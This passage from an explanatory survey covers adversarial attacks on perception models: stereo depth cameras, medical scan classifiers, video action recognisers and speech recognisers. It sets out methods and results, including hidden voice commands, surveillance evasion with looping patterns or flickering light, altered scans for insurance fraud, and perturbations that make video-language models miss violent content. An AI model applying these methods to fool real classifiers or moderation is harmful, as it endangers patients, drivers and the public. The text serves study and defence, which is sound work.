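Some recent physical attacks target a car's distance estimates instead of its sign recognition. Many vehicles and robots estimate distance with a pair of cameras. A program matches each point in the left picture to the same point in the right one, and the further apart the two positions are, the nearer the object is. Stripes make this matching ambiguous. If a pattern repeats every s pixels, a match that is off by s fits about as well as the correct one, so the program may calculate the wrong distance.

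*Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds*, a September 2026 news release from the University of Florida, describes a test of this weakness on a real vehicle. Researchers projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a car, and the vehicle's system underestimated the distance to part of the car by enough to trigger an automatic response such as braking. The team found the same weakness in several sensors, AI models and conventional algorithms.

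*DepthVanish* (2025) reports that simply repeating a pattern within a small patch had almost no effect. The system estimated the patch's distance as 7.1 metres, when the true distance was 7. The researchers therefore optimised the spacing of the pattern as well. Zhao, Huai and colleagues (2026), in *Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-Scale*, instead designed a camouflage texture to cover a whole object, which also produced false depths.

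These systems output a distance rather than a label, so none of this is evidence about classifiers. The fault lies partly in the geometry of matching two pictures, so it also affects algorithms that involve no AI. But it is more closely connected to normal use than most sign attacks are, because fences and other regularly spaced objects can cause the same error with no attacker present, as the Florida researchers point out. Ordinary damage may also cause it. In *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (2026), researchers put a scratched glass cover over only one of a stereo camera's two lenses, and a false surface appeared much closer than the real scene.

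## Medical scans

Attacks on medical scans avoid most of the difficulties of attacks on road signs. Hospitals take scans in standard positions and pass them to the classifier as files, so an attacker who can edit the file doesn't have to account for distance, angle or weather. The attacker can add noise too faint to see, or redraw the anatomy so that the scan appears to support a different diagnosis.

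### Adding and removing tumours

In *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety*, Zhou, Zuley and colleagues (2021) altered the anatomy shown in mammograms. They collected 4,346 mammograms from 1,284 women, 366 of whom had biopsy-confirmed breast cancer, and trained a classifier to distinguish images with cancer from those without. They also trained two image generators, one to insert cancerous tissue into a mammogram and one to remove it. They trained each generator in a generative adversarial network, in which one network makes images and another learns to distinguish them from real ones.

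On unaltered test images, the classifier correctly labelled 44 of the 74 with cancer and 319 of the 364 without. The generators then altered these 363 images, removing cancer from the first group and adding artificial cancer to the second. The classifier labelled 42 of the 44 images with cancer removed (95.5%) as negative and 209 of the 319 with cancer added (65.5%) as positive, for a total of 251 wrong diagnoses (69.1%). However, it had missed 30 of the 74 cancers even without an attack, and the researchers tested only this one model.

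These images do not clearly meet the definition of an adversarial example, which requires the original label to remain correct. If a generator removes every visible sign of a tumour, "no cancer" is the correct label for the image, even though the patient still has cancer, and a perfect classifier would give that label too. Adversarial training would not help, because the correct label for the image has changed.

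One result fits this interpretation. The AUC, a standard measure of a classifier, is the probability that the classifier scores a randomly chosen positive image higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Zhou and colleagues found an AUC of 0.82 on the real images, judged against biopsy results, and 0.94 on the altered images, judged against the diagnoses the generators were imitating. The generators may also have left traces that affect the classifier but mean nothing to a doctor. The study can't settle this because nobody asked radiologists to diagnose the altered images.

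Five breast imaging specialists judged whether each of 436 mammograms was real or altered; half were altered. They then studied 100 altered images beside the originals and judged a new set of 440.

| Radiologist's experience | Altered images spotted | Real images recognised | Altered images spotted after teaching | Real images recognised after teaching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 years | 29% | 94% | 30% | 85% |
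| 13 years | 51% | 65% | 65% | 49% |
| 12 years | 35% | 100% | 51% | 97% |
| 7 years | 71% | 94% | 70% | 95% |
| Under 1 year | 44% | 61% | 27% | 65% |

Radiologists spotted 29% to 71% of the altered images, but this range is usually reported without the false alarms. The least experienced reader spotted 44% of the altered images but also mistook 39% of the real ones for altered ones, which is little better than guessing. Only the reader with seven years' experience was good at both spotting altered images and recognising real ones. Teaching clearly helped one reader, while the one with 13 years' experience mostly became more likely to call any image altered.

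The test was harder than clinical work in some ways, because the readers saw only single images at reduced resolution. They also lacked the patient's history and earlier scans, which might have shown that a tumour had appeared or vanished implausibly. But they had more reason to be suspicious than a radiologist normally does.

### Changes too faint to see

In *Using Adversarial Images to Assess the Stability of Deep Learning Models*, Joel, Umrao and colleagues (2021) trained three classifiers to recognise cancer, using 2,600 lung nodules from CT scans, 1,696 breast lesions from mammograms and 4,000 brain lesions from MRI scans. They then attacked each classifier with projected gradient descent (PGD), using full access to its parameters and without altering the anatomy in the scans. The largest change allowed to any pixel in the table, 0.004, is about one of 255 brightness steps.

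| Scan | Clean accuracy | ε = 0.001 | ε = 0.002 | ε = 0.004 | 100% minus clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CT | 75.41% | 41.84% | 26.92% | 25.64% | 24.59% |
| Mammogram | 76.43% | 45.36% | 27.68% | 23.93% | 23.57% |
| MRI | 93.64% | 61.36% | 24.32% | 6.36% | 6.36% |

The final column shows that the attack was even more effective than the accuracy figures suggest. With only two labels, reversing every answer also corrects the wrong ones, so accuracy becomes 100% minus its original value. The results at 0.004 match this almost exactly. The attack probably pushed each scan away from the model's own first answer, whether or not that answer was correct. Nearly all of the 25.64% of scans that the CT model still classified correctly were therefore ones it had misread before the attack, so they aren't evidence that it withstood the attack.

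At a budget of 0.002, adversarial training raised accuracy to 67.72% for CT, 63.39% for mammograms and 87.20% for MRI, still below the original models' accuracy on unaltered scans.

Joel and colleagues offer weak evidence for their conclusion that medical scans are easier to attack than photographs. They compared the scans with CIFAR-10 pictures, on which a classifier kept 71.90% accuracy under the same attack at 0.004. But CIFAR-10 pictures are tiny, and Carlini and Wagner fooled Inception v3 on full-sized photographs with changes of about the same size.

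Researchers have nevertheless suggested several reasons why scans might be easier targets:

- Scans of the same body part look much alike, so a small change can move one a long way in the network's internal representation, relative to the others.
- The networks are often larger than the task needs, which can make the loss rise steeply around each scan.
- Diseased tissue can resemble its background, and labelled scans are scarce. Hasan, Alghamdi and Nayeem (2026) list both problems in their review of earlier research in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness and Clinical Safety of Quantized Hierarchical Transformers*.
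- Most medical classifiers adapt one of a few well-known ImageNet networks, so an attacker can easily build a similar surrogate.

Scans look alike, which may also help defenders. *LatAtk* (2025), which describes another attack on medical images, cites earlier findings that attacks on scans need smaller perturbations but are easier to detect. In *Comparing Detection Schemes for Adversarial Images against Deep Learning Models*, Joel, Avesta and colleagues (2023) trained a separate network to tell attacked scans from clean ones. With a maximum perturbation of 0.004, its accuracy was 100% for CT and mammograms and 90% for MRI. It was less accurate on smaller perturbations, and it had trained on attacks much like those in the test. An attacker who knew about the detector could try to fool both it and the classifier.

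The 2021 study also gives some support to the reliability claim. The researchers removed the fifth of test scans whose labels changed under the smallest perturbations, and accuracy on the rest was 3.7 to 5.9 percentage points higher than on the full set. Based on these figures, with no attack, the models misclassified about 48% of the removed CT scans, 38% of the removed mammograms and 27% of the removed MRI scans, compared with 19%, 20% and 1% of the rest. The models were therefore more likely to misclassify scans that were unusually easy to attack, and a hospital could send such scans to a radiologist. The model's confidence score might identify many of the same scans with less computation.

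### What radiologists and models rely on

In *Differences between human and machine perception in medical diagnosis*, Makino, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2022) blurred images to find out which features radiologists and neural networks depend on. Ten radiologists read the same 720 breast exams, each left sharp or blurred at one of eight strengths chosen at random, and judged whether each breast had a malignant lesion. The researchers ran the networks on every exam at every strength.

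Blurring made both the networks and the radiologists worse at recognising microcalcifications, tiny calcium deposits that appear as white specks. For soft tissue lesions such as masses, the networks relied on fine detail that the radiologists didn't need, so blurring made the networks less confident and worse at separating cancer from other cases but had almost no effect on the radiologists.

Much of that detail was outside the regions the radiologists found most suspicious. Seven radiologists marked these regions in 120 of the exams. For soft tissue lesions, blurring everything outside the marked regions hurt the networks' performance about as much as blurring the whole image, while blurring only the marked regions hurt it less.

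The networks did not need this detail, however. When Makino and colleagues trained networks on blurred images, the networks separated soft tissue cancers from other cases about as well as those trained and tested on sharp images. The exams contained only about 30 malignant soft tissue lesions, so the size of these effects is uncertain. But patients sometimes move and blur their mammograms, so this is better evidence about normal use than any attack on a scan. It also suggests one way a faint perturbation could work, by changing detail that a network uses and a radiologist ignores.

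### Attacking only the background

A newer attack deliberately leaves the diseased area untouched. Ghosh, Baidya and colleagues (2026), in *When Background Matters*, tested it on six models that describe scans in words, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and two specialised medical models. The attack works as follows:

1. A language model writes a plausible but wrong diagnosis for the scan.
2. Another program outlines the area that matters for the diagnosis.
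3. The attack perturbs ten patches of the background by up to 16/255, using four CLIP encoders as surrogates, so that the patches resemble a target image containing the wrong diagnosis.
4. An extra term in the loss, log(A_f) − log(A_b), draws attention away from the diseased area. A_f and A_b are the amounts of attention that a surrogate gives to the diseased area and to the background.

Unlike in the redrawn mammograms, the diseased area does not change, so the correct diagnosis stays the same. In one example, a model's report on a brain MRI changed from a possible tumour to a normal scan.

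A language model scored the attacks from 0 to 1, with higher scores for wrong diagnoses that remained plausible, so the scores are not misdiagnosis rates. The attack scored 0.68 on BioMedLlama-Vision and about 0.39 on MedVLM-R1, both medical models, and just under 0.5 on Gemini 2.5 Pro. On Qwen2.5-VL, an open general-purpose model, the score fell from 0.74 to 0.43 when the limit on pixel changes was lowered from 16/255 to 4/255.

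Three medical interns, supervised by a senior expert, rated 30 attacked images for each type of scan. They gave the new attack 3.5 for preserving image quality, compared with 3.1 and 1.5 for two older attacks. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that the attack is stealthy enough to deceive experts. This goes further than the evidence, because rating image quality is a different task from picking out altered scans among genuine ones, and the raters were not radiologists.

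### Who would gain

In *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues (2018) argue that some of the most likely attackers already work in healthcare. American insurers pay doctors and hospitals according to codes for each diagnosis and treatment, and some providers already choose codes that overpay them. One estimate put the cost of medical fraud as high as $272 billion in 2011. The researchers predict that insurers will start to require an algorithm's confirmation before paying for certain treatments, which would let anyone who could control the algorithm's answer control the payment.

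A Florida dermatologist received a 22-year prison sentence after performing more than 3,000 unnecessary operations. If an insurer had required a classifier to confirm from photographs that each operation was necessary, the dermatologist could have added noise to the photographs to make the classifier approve them. Drug companies could similarly alter scans to make a trial look successful, and insurers could alter eye scans to avoid paying for surgery.

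A fraudster could also submit a scan from someone who has the disease. But scans can be nearly as distinctive as fingerprints, so an insurer could compare each one with the patient's earlier scans, or search for scans of the same body under another name. The patient's own scan with faint noise added would pass both checks because the noise leaves the anatomy unchanged.

This makes a good case for a motive, but a dermatologist who has the photographs probably doesn't have the classifier's parameters. Finlayson and colleagues attacked classifiers for eye disease, collapsed lungs and skin cancer, changing each pixel value by at most 0.02 of its range, or about 5 levels out of 255. When they used the classifiers' parameters, accuracy fell to 0% on all three. When they built the attacks on surrogate classifiers instead, accuracy fell to 0.01% for eye disease, 15.1% for collapsed lungs and 37.9%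 for skin cancer. But each surrogate had the same design as its target, which a real attacker might have to guess. Hasan and colleagues found a much larger gap between the two kinds of attack on a malaria classifier that was 97.90% accurate on clean images. Its accuracy fell to 0% when the attacker had the parameters, but only to 81% when the attack was transferred from another model.

The attacker also has to alter the file without anyone noticing. Finlayson and colleagues suggest that the scanner or camera could store a hash of each image, a short code computed from the file that would almost certainly change if anyone edited a pixel. A patch stuck to the lens would get round this because it alters the picture before the device computes the hash. In their tests, patches designed on surrogate models cut accuracy to below 10%. But a patch, unlike faint noise, is plainly visible in the picture.

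The protection a clinician provides depends on who the attacker is. Zhou and colleagues point out that if an outsider adds invisible noise to a scan, a radiologist who reads it can still see the tumour and may notice that the classifier's answer doesn't fit. In the dermatology example, the clinician is the attacker, so an independent reviewer would have to catch the fraud. Finlayson and colleagues reply that a fraudster could choose borderline cases, on which specialists already disagree. That would make the fraud hard to prove, but it would also limit the fraudster to cases where the classifier might have approved the payment without the attack.

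Image generators are now an easier option for fraudsters. In *Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used image models from OpenAI and Google to add signs of disease to normal chest X-rays. Four radiologists, viewing one image at a time, identified only 34.0% of the fakes as AI-generated and wrongly flagged 7.6% of real X-rays. When they saw a fake they had missed beside a real X-ray of the same disease, they picked out the fake about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But an insurer's reviewer would not usually have a matching real X-ray to compare.

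The researchers did not test insurance fraud, or whether the fakes would pass an identity check against a patient's earlier scans. But a forged X-ray could deceive a human reviewer as well as a classifier, and a forger doesn't need the classifier's parameters or a surrogate model to make one. So a fraudster who can edit the file has less need for adversarial noise than in 2018. A hash stored when the scanner takes the image would expose either kind of tampering.

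## Video

A video classifier assigns one label to a sequence of frames. Most research on attacking these classifiers concerns action recognition, where the labels are activities such as "ironing" or "juggling balls". C3D, a 2015 network, takes 16 frames of 112 by 112 pixels, or about 600,000 numbers. I3D, from 2017, can take 90 frames of 224 by 224 pixels, or about 13.5 million.

An attacker can compute a gradient for every frame of a video, just as for a photograph. They can spread a faint change over all the frames, confine it to a few, or vary it from frame to frame. But they may not know which frames the classifier will group together, and a change that is faint in a still picture can be obvious when it flickers.

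### Changing only a few frames

Some classifiers first compute optical flow, an estimate of how far each point moves between one frame and the next, and then classify the movement. Inkawhich, Inkawhich and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks for Optical Flow-Based Action Recognition Classifiers*, attacked one that they had trained on UCF-101, a collection of 13,320 YouTube clips of 101 activities. The usual flow algorithms have no convenient gradient, so the researchers chose a target that estimates flow with a neural network. Their most effective attack works as follows:

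1. Compute the gradient for each of the 11 frames in the stack.
2. Pick the frame with the largest average gradient, to which the answer is most sensitive.
3. Apply the fast gradient sign method to that frame.
4. If the label is still correct, recompute the gradients and alter another frame.

Accuracy fell from 74.01% to 3.80% at the smallest budget tested, 0.005, which is about one step of 255 if the scale runs from 0 to 1. Successful attacks altered fewer than three frames on average. Across all budgets, more than 40% of successful attacks altered only one frame.

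The attack was much weaker against classifiers that used other flow algorithms. At the same budget, their accuracy fell from about 69% to 62% and 65%, even though the attacker could check the classifier's output after altering each frame. Accuracy fell to about 25% only when the budget was seven times larger. Altering a few frames may also have no effect on newer video models that sample only some of the frames.

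### Attacking a live stream

A surveillance system classifies video as it arrives, usually by sliding a window along the stream. Li, Song and colleagues (2018) point out in *Adversarial Perturbations Against Real-Time Video Classification Systems* that an attacker cannot compute a perturbation for frames the camera has not yet recorded, and does not know where each window will begin.

The starting point matters because the best perturbation for a frame depends on the frame's position in the window. Li and colleagues computed perturbations for the same frames in the fifth and ninth positions. The correlation between each frame's two perturbations averaged only 0.39, where 1 would mean the same pattern.

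A universal perturbation, like those for photographs, solves the first problem because the attacker can prepare it in advance. To solve the second, the researchers played a 16-frame pattern in a loop. Any 16 consecutive frames of the stream then contain the whole pattern, though it may start partway through. The attacker therefore has only 16 cases to cover, and looks for a pattern p that minimises

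λ · Σ −log[1 − Q(x + pₒ)] + Σ −log Q(x + pₒ)

Here Q is the probability the classifier gives to the correct label, and pₒ is the pattern shifted by o frames. The first sum covers clips of the activity the attacker wants to hide, and the second covers clips of everything else. Both include all 16 shifts. The second sum keeps the system working normally on other activities, so a shoplifter could go unrecognised without many strange labels alerting the staff. The number λ sets the balance between the two aims.

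Li and colleagues tested the attack on C3D, using UCF-101 and Jester, a set of short clips showing 27 hand gestures. They changed each colour value by at most 10 on a scale of 0 to 255. The table shows the share of clips misclassified, averaged over all starting points.

| Activity to hide | Pattern made for one starting point | Looping pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Applying lipstick (UCF-101) | 68.26% | 84% |
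| Sliding hand right (Jester) | 52.42% | 85.14% |
| Shaking hands (Jester) | 57.78% | 79.03% |

In the first two cases, the classifier still labelled more than 80% of the other clips correctly. Shaking hands was harder to hide, probably because no other gesture in the collection involves a similar movement.

These rates are for single clips, but an activity may span many. If a system raised an alarm whenever it recognised shoplifting in any one clip, the attacker would have to hide it in every clip. Hiding a whole activity could therefore be much harder than these rates suggest, but real systems smooth their scores over time, so the difference is hard to estimate.

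The attacker also needs a lot of access. Li and colleagues assume the attacker knows the classifier and its training data and can alter the stream between the camera and the classifier. An attacker with that much control could replay old footage instead, although a guard watching the screen might notice.

### Flickering light

*Over-the-Air Adversarial Flickering Attacks against Video Recognition Networks* (Pony, Naeh and Mannor, 2020) describes an attack that adds the same amounts of red, green and blue to every pixel in a frame and varies those amounts over time. The attacker chooses only three numbers per frame, or 270 for a 90-frame clip. A coloured lamp can produce roughly the same effect, so the attack doesn't need access to the video stream.

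The usual perturbation budget says little about how visible a flicker is, so the researchers used two other measures. If δₜ is the colour shift in frame t, then

- thickness is the average size of δₜ;
- roughness is the average size of δₜ₊₁ − δₜ, the change from one frame to the next.

Thickness and roughness are both percentages of the full colour range. For one juggling video, a larger but smoother pattern (7.45% thickness, 2.20% roughness) was less noticeable than a smaller but rougher one (2.97% thickness, 4.84% roughness).

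The researchers attacked I3D on videos from Kinetics-400, a collection of about 275,000 clips of 400 activities. They had full access to the model's parameters and counted any wrong label as a success.

| Pattern | Success | Thickness | Roughness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made for one video | 100% | 1.0% | 0.83% |
| Made for one activity | 90.2% | 13.0% | 10.6% |
| Made for all videos | 93.0% | 15.5% | 15.7% |
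| Made for all videos and any starting point | 83.1% | 18.0% | 14.0% |

Only the first pattern is faint. A thickness of 18% is an average shift of about 46 steps out of 255. Pony and colleagues acknowledge that people can see this flicker, so the attacker has to hope that viewers think it comes from a lamp.

Random flicker also fooled I3D up to 48.0% of the time when no colour could shift by more than 20% of its range, compared with 93.0% for the pattern made for all videos. This gives the reliability claim some support, because a faulty lamp or camera can produce strong flicker without an attacker. On three other networks, the most damaging kind of random flicker succeeded 42% to 58% of the time at the same limit, compared with 56% to 75% for patterns transferred from a different network.

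For the real-world test, the researchers controlled a smart bulb over Wi-Fi while someone performed actions in front of a camera. They kept the bulb at about half brightness so that it could get both lighter and darker, and smoothed the flicker pattern because a bulb cannot change colour instantly. In one example, I3D's prediction changed from "ironing" to "drawing" a few seconds after the flicker began, once its 90-frame window had filled with altered frames. The attack can work through a real lamp and camera, but Pony and colleagues give only example videos and no success rate. For the fainter version, they also had to film the scene beforehand.

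### Shuffling the frames

If a perturbation depends on the order of the frames, a defender can try changing the order. In *Temporal Shuffling for Defending Deep Action Recognition Models against Adversarial Attacks*, Hwang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) first checked how much reordering would hurt the classifier. They took 1,900 Kinetics-400 videos that four models all labelled correctly, and replaced all the frames in each video with copies of one frame. The models still labelled 62% to 69% of these motionless videos correctly. The models evidently rely heavily on objects and backgrounds, such as a horse in a field, so they can tolerate some reordering of frames.

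The perturbations were much more sensitive to frame order. The researchers attacked each video with 30 gradient steps at a budget of 4/255. Their defence then replaced each short stretch with frames from a random nearby position, repeated this ten times and combined the model's predictions.

| Model | Attacked, no defence | Attacked, shuffled | Attacker knows about shuffling | No attack, shuffled |
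|---|---|---|---|---|
| I3D | 0.3% | 94.1% | 97.6% | 97.7% |
| SlowFast | 2.3% | 89.1% | 94.8% | 95.9% |
| ir-CSN | 8.3% | 70.3% | 74.3% | 88.1% |
| X3D | 1.8% | 37.6% | 52.2% | 90.8% |

Shuffling restored nearly all of I3D's accuracy but little more than a third of X3D's. It also raised accuracy under the flickering attack from 29–37% to 71–83%.

The results in the fourth column are suspicious. Hwang and colleagues let an attacker adapt to the defence by averaging the gradient over many random orders, but this attacker did worse on all four models than one who knew nothing about shuffling. An attacker can always ignore what they know, so a good adaptive attack should do at least as well. The researchers suggest that there are too many possible orders to average over. But the averaging attack was also weaker when there was no defence, so these figures probably overstate how well shuffling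 works.

An attacker can also adapt more simply by adding the same pattern to every frame, which shuffling cannot disturb. Hwang and colleagues tested such patterns without the defence, and accuracy fell to between 8.3% and 27.5%. This attack is weaker than one that varies over time, but it would probably reduce accuracy more on shuffled videos for most of these models.

Later results support this suspicion. *VCR-Bench* (Plinskiy, Gushchin and colleagues, 2026) tested shuffling at 8/255, twice the earlier budget, and averaged the results over many models. Under a standard repeated gradient attack, shuffling raised accuracy only from 5.2% to 5.3%, while rotating the picture raised it to 14.0%. The paper does not specify for each defence whether the attack took it into account, so the larger budget may not be the only reason for the difference from the earlier results.

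### An attack with no queries

*FeatureFool* (Tang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) disguises a video without querying the target classifier or running a repeated search. It takes an unrelated video, finds the frame with the most movement and runs the video through an open classifier. It then computes which pixels in that frame contributed most to the classifier's answer, and adds a faint copy of this map to every frame of the video to be disguised.

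The attack succeeded 70% to 72% of the time on C3D and 72% to 74% on I3D, in tests on 100 videos from each of three datasets. Shuffling reduced these rates only to between 62% and 66%. But C3D was already ten years old and I3D eight, and the versions tested were not very accurate. C3D labelled 83.54% of unaltered UCF-101 videos correctly, compared with 96.1% of clips for the C3D that Li and colleagues attacked. In the main tests, the map also came from a network with the same design and training data as the target. When the designs differed, the success rate fell to between 64% and 68%.

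Tang and colleagues call the change barely perceptible. Their picture-quality scores imply that each colour value typically changes by 8 or 9 steps out of 255, about as much as changing every pixel by the maximum allowed under an 8/255 limit.

They also tested two open video-language models from 2024, VideoLLaMA2 and ShareGPT4Video, which answer questions about videos. They altered 60 clips of violence, crime or pornography and asked the models whether each clip contained such material. The models missed it 76.25% and 71.25% of the time. Under a weaker attack, they missed it 11.25% and 12.5% of the time, so they probably recognise most of these clips when unaltered. With only 60 clips, the margin of error is about plus or minus 11 percentage points.

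### Newer models and working systems

Plinskiy and colleagues ran a broader comparison of 19 classifiers on 100 Kinetics-400 videos. The average success rate of their attacks ranged from 49.5% on TAdaFormer to 76.9% on R(2+1)D. UniFormerV2 was the most accurate on clean videos, at 86.73%, but attacks on it succeeded 68.9% of the time on average. These averages include some weak attacks, and the most effective ones reduced the models' average accuracy to less than 6%.

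Attackers may be able to fool a video model without knowing what task it performs. Many developers build on open "foundation" models, which turn a video into lists of numbers that a smaller model can use for a particular task. In *From Pretrain to Pain*, Lu, Yu and colleagues (2025) compute perturbations that change those lists as much as possible. They report that the attack works across 24 video tasks without access to the final model's task, training data or answers.

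Attacks designed for single images do not always work on video-language models. *VidDoS* (2026) describes attempts to waste a model's computing time by lengthening its answers, rather than to cause a wrong label. Earlier image attacks had almost no effect, apparently because the models average over frames, which cancels out changes that differ from one frame to the next. A pattern repeated on every frame would survive that averaging, which may help explain Tang and colleagues' success.

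There is very little evidence about deployed systems. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models*, a 2026 survey, found fewer attacks on video-language models than on models that read still images, and no consistent way of testing them. Many tests use 100 videos or fewer. Researchers tested the live-stream, flickering and no-query attacks on models they ran themselves, so the attacks did not have to get past a video service's compression, frame selection or other checks. Plinskiy and colleagues warn that their results may not carry over to deployed systems. The smart-bulb demonstration used a real camera, but the classifier, I3D, ran on the researchers' own computer.

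## Speech recognition

Unlike a video classifier, a speech recogniser labels each short slice of sound, then joins the labels into text. DeepSpeech, an open recogniser that many early attacks targeted, takes in 16,000 numbers for each second of audio. It divides each second into 50 slices and measures the sound's strength at different frequencies in each slice. A neural network then gives every slice a probability for each letter, a space, and a "blank" that adds nothing to the text.

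The program produces the text by merging repeated labels and then deleting the blanks. If "–" is the blank, the sequence a a b – – b becomes "abb". Many sequences give the same text. With three slices, the word "hi" can come from hhi, hii, –hi, h–i or hi–, and its probability is the sum of their probabilities.

Forcing a speech recogniser to output a chosen sentence is harder than changing one image label. An ImageNet classifier has 1,000 possible answers, but two seconds of speech contain 100 slices with 28 possible labels each, which gives more than 10¹⁴⁴ sequences. The attacker needs every letter in the right order and doesn't know in advance which slices should carry which letters. Causing any error at all is easier, but a misspelling such as "sentense" for "sentence" is of little use to an attacker.

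### Forcing a chosen sentence

Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Audio Adversarial Examples*, avoided having to place the letters themselves by using the loss that trains DeepSpeech:

loss(x, p) = −log Σ_π Π_i y_i(π_i)

Here p is the text the attacker wants, π runs over every sequence of labels that reduces to p, and y_i(π_i) is the probability the network gives label π_i in slice i. Lowering this loss raises the total probability of the target text, wherever its letters fall in the recording. As in their attack on photographs, Carlini and Wagner minimised a weighted sum of the loss and the size of the perturbation, but they also kept the perturbation below a loudness limit. Whenever they found a perturbation that worked, they lowered the limit and searched again, until they could find no quieter one.

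They measured loudness in decibels (dB), a logarithmic scale. If the largest value in the perturbation is a and the largest in the recording is b, the perturbation's relative level is 20 · log₁₀(a/b). At −31 dB, a/b is 10^(−31/20), or 0.028, so the perturbation's peak amplitude is about 2.8% of the recording's. Each further drop of 20 dB divides the perturbation's amplitude by ten.

With full access to DeepSpeech's parameters, they attacked 100 recordings of speech, choosing ten wrong sentences at random for each. The attack produced the exact sentence every time. The average perturbation was at −31 dB, roughly the difference between the background noise in a quiet room and a person talking. But the levels ranged widely, with 95% between −15 dB and −45 dB, or about 18% and 0.6% of the recording's amplitude. They also tried some variations:

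| Goal | Average level | Share of the recording's amplitude |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen sentence | −31 dB | 2.8% |
| Chosen sentence, simpler decoding | −38 dB | 1.3% |
| 50 letters per second, the most DeepSpeech can write | −18 dB | 13% |
| Chosen sentence from classical music | −20 dB | 10% |
| No text at all | below −45 dB | under 0.6% |

The second row assumes that the recogniser takes the most likely label for each slice of audio. Silencing speech was the easiest task, which may explain why longer recordings were easier to turn into a given sentence. The attacker can suppress the sounds they don't need and keep those that help.

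These results strongly support the claim that adversarial examples exist for DeepSpeech, but a little random noise could undo the perturbations. Carlini and Wagner could make them withstand noise by raising their level about 10 dB (3 times the amplitude), or MP3 compression by raising it about 15 dB (6 times the amplitude). None of their examples worked when they played the sound through a loudspeaker and recorded it again.

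### Hiding the change under louder sounds

A limit on amplitude does not reflect how people hear. *Dompteur* (2021) describes three relevant features of hearing. People cannot hear sounds below a certain level even in silence, and that level varies with frequency. A loud tone, for instance at 1,000 Hz, hides quieter sounds at nearby frequencies. The ear also needs a moment to recover after a loud sound. MP3 compression uses these effects to discard sounds people would not notice.

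Schönherr, Kohls and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding*, used these effects to hide commands from listeners in an attack on Kaldi, another open recogniser. When 22 people typed what they heard, they got 12.59% of words wrong in the original recordings and 12.61% in the altered ones, and nobody made out the hidden text. But the masking made the attack less reliable. Without it, about 2% of the words in Kaldi's transcripts differed from the attacker's text. When the researchers let the perturbation exceed the hearing thresholds by at most 20 dB, 36% differed.

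Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, managed to keep the success rate at 100%. They attacked Lingvo, a more modern recogniser, with full access to its parameters. For each moment of the recording, they calculated a threshold θ(k), the level below which the recording itself would hide a sound at frequency k. They then added a penalty to the loss:

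average over k of max(p(k) − θ(k), 0)

where p(k) is the perturbation's level at that frequency. The penalty is zero wherever the perturbation stays under the threshold, so it can be quite strong where the speech is loud. The search first found a small perturbation that worked, and only then applied the penalty, because minimising both terms from the start was too difficult.

All 1,000 attacked recordings produced the chosen sentence exactly. By comparison, Lingvo transcribed only 58.6% of the unaltered recordings without any mistake. The researchers then ran three listening tests with a total of about 80 people, who wore headphones and could replay the clips:

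| Test | Unaltered clips | Carlini and Wagner's attack | Masked attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heard noise in a single clip | 19% | 66% | 23% |
| Picked out the original from a pair | 50% (guessing) | 82% | 66% |
| Judged a clip identical to the original | 85% | 24% | 76% |

The first test is the closest to a real attack, because a victim would not usually have the original recording to compare. Masking almost removed the difference in that test. In the other two tests, people could sometimes detect the change when they had both versions, so it is not completely inaudible.

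### Playing the sound through the air

A loudspeaker and a microphone alter the sound, and so does the room. The microphone picks up the direct sound followed by fainter, delayed echoes from the walls and furniture. If h(m) is the strength of the echo that arrives m time steps late, the recording at time n is

Σ_m h(m) · x(n − m)

An attacker can simulate many rooms and look for an audio perturbation that works on average across them, much as attackers of road signs averaged over viewing conditions.

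Yakura and Sakuma (2018), in *Robust Audio Adversarial Example for a Physical Attack*, used 615 recorded echo patterns in this way. They also added random noise and confined the perturbation to frequencies between 1,000 and 4,000 Hz, which loudspeakers and microphones handled with little distortion. They hid three short phrases, such as "open the door", in four-second clips of a Bach cello suite and a pop song, then played the clips half a metre from a microphone. For every combination of clip and phrase, they found a version that DeepSpeech transcribed as the target phrase in all ten plays, and also in ten FM radio broadcasts.

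The researchers found the versions that worked ten times out of ten by searching for them. For each combination, they played 500 intermediate versions ten times each, which took more than 18 hours, and reported the quietest one that never failed. An attacker without a similar set-up could not choose a version as well.

The perturbations were also loud. Yakura and Sakuma report signal-to-noise ratios, which compare the average power of the original sound with that of the perturbation, so a higher ratio means a quieter perturbation. The ratios ranged from 13.4 dB, where the perturbation has about 21% of the music's amplitude, down to 0.2 dB, where it is nearly as strong as the music. Between 32% and 56% of listeners noticed something abnormal, and some compared it to a bad phone call. But none of the 25 people who heard each clip made out the phrase, and at most two could pick it from a list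 of eight.

*Imperio* (2019) gives a better idea of how often an attack works without such a search. It describes attacks on Kaldi in a laboratory with adjustable echo. The researchers made 20 examples for each condition, played each one five times and counted those that produced the exact target text:

| Time for the echo to die away | Short echoes simulated | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.42 seconds | 5 of 20 | 5 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
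| 0.51 seconds | 1 of 20 | 2 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| 0.65 seconds | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 2 of 20 |

In the room with the least echo, also hiding the perturbation below the hearing thresholds reduced the values in the first row to 0, 0 and 2. In three other rooms, one or two examples in 20 worked with a clear path from loudspeaker to microphone. One worked from outside an office with the door open.

*Imperio* concludes that an attacker does better with a generic room simulation than with one adapted to the actual room, but the evidence is mixed. Across speech, music and birdsong, each approach produced six working examples out of 60, although the generic ones came closer to the target text on average. The results do suggest that an attacker doesn't need to measure the room first.

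An attack that has to survive playback is much harder to hide. Qin and colleagues' masked examples never worked in simulated rooms. Stronger examples designed for echo worked 63% of the time, but every listener heard noise in them. Examples that combined both methods worked about 50% of the time, and 83% of listeners still heard noise, compared with 6% for clean clips. Ettenhofer, Schulze and Pizzi (2023), in *An Integrated Algorithm for Robust and Imperceptible Audio Adversarial Examples*, found the same trade-off when they optimised for masking and echo together. The noise was less noticeable, but the transcripts contained more errors.

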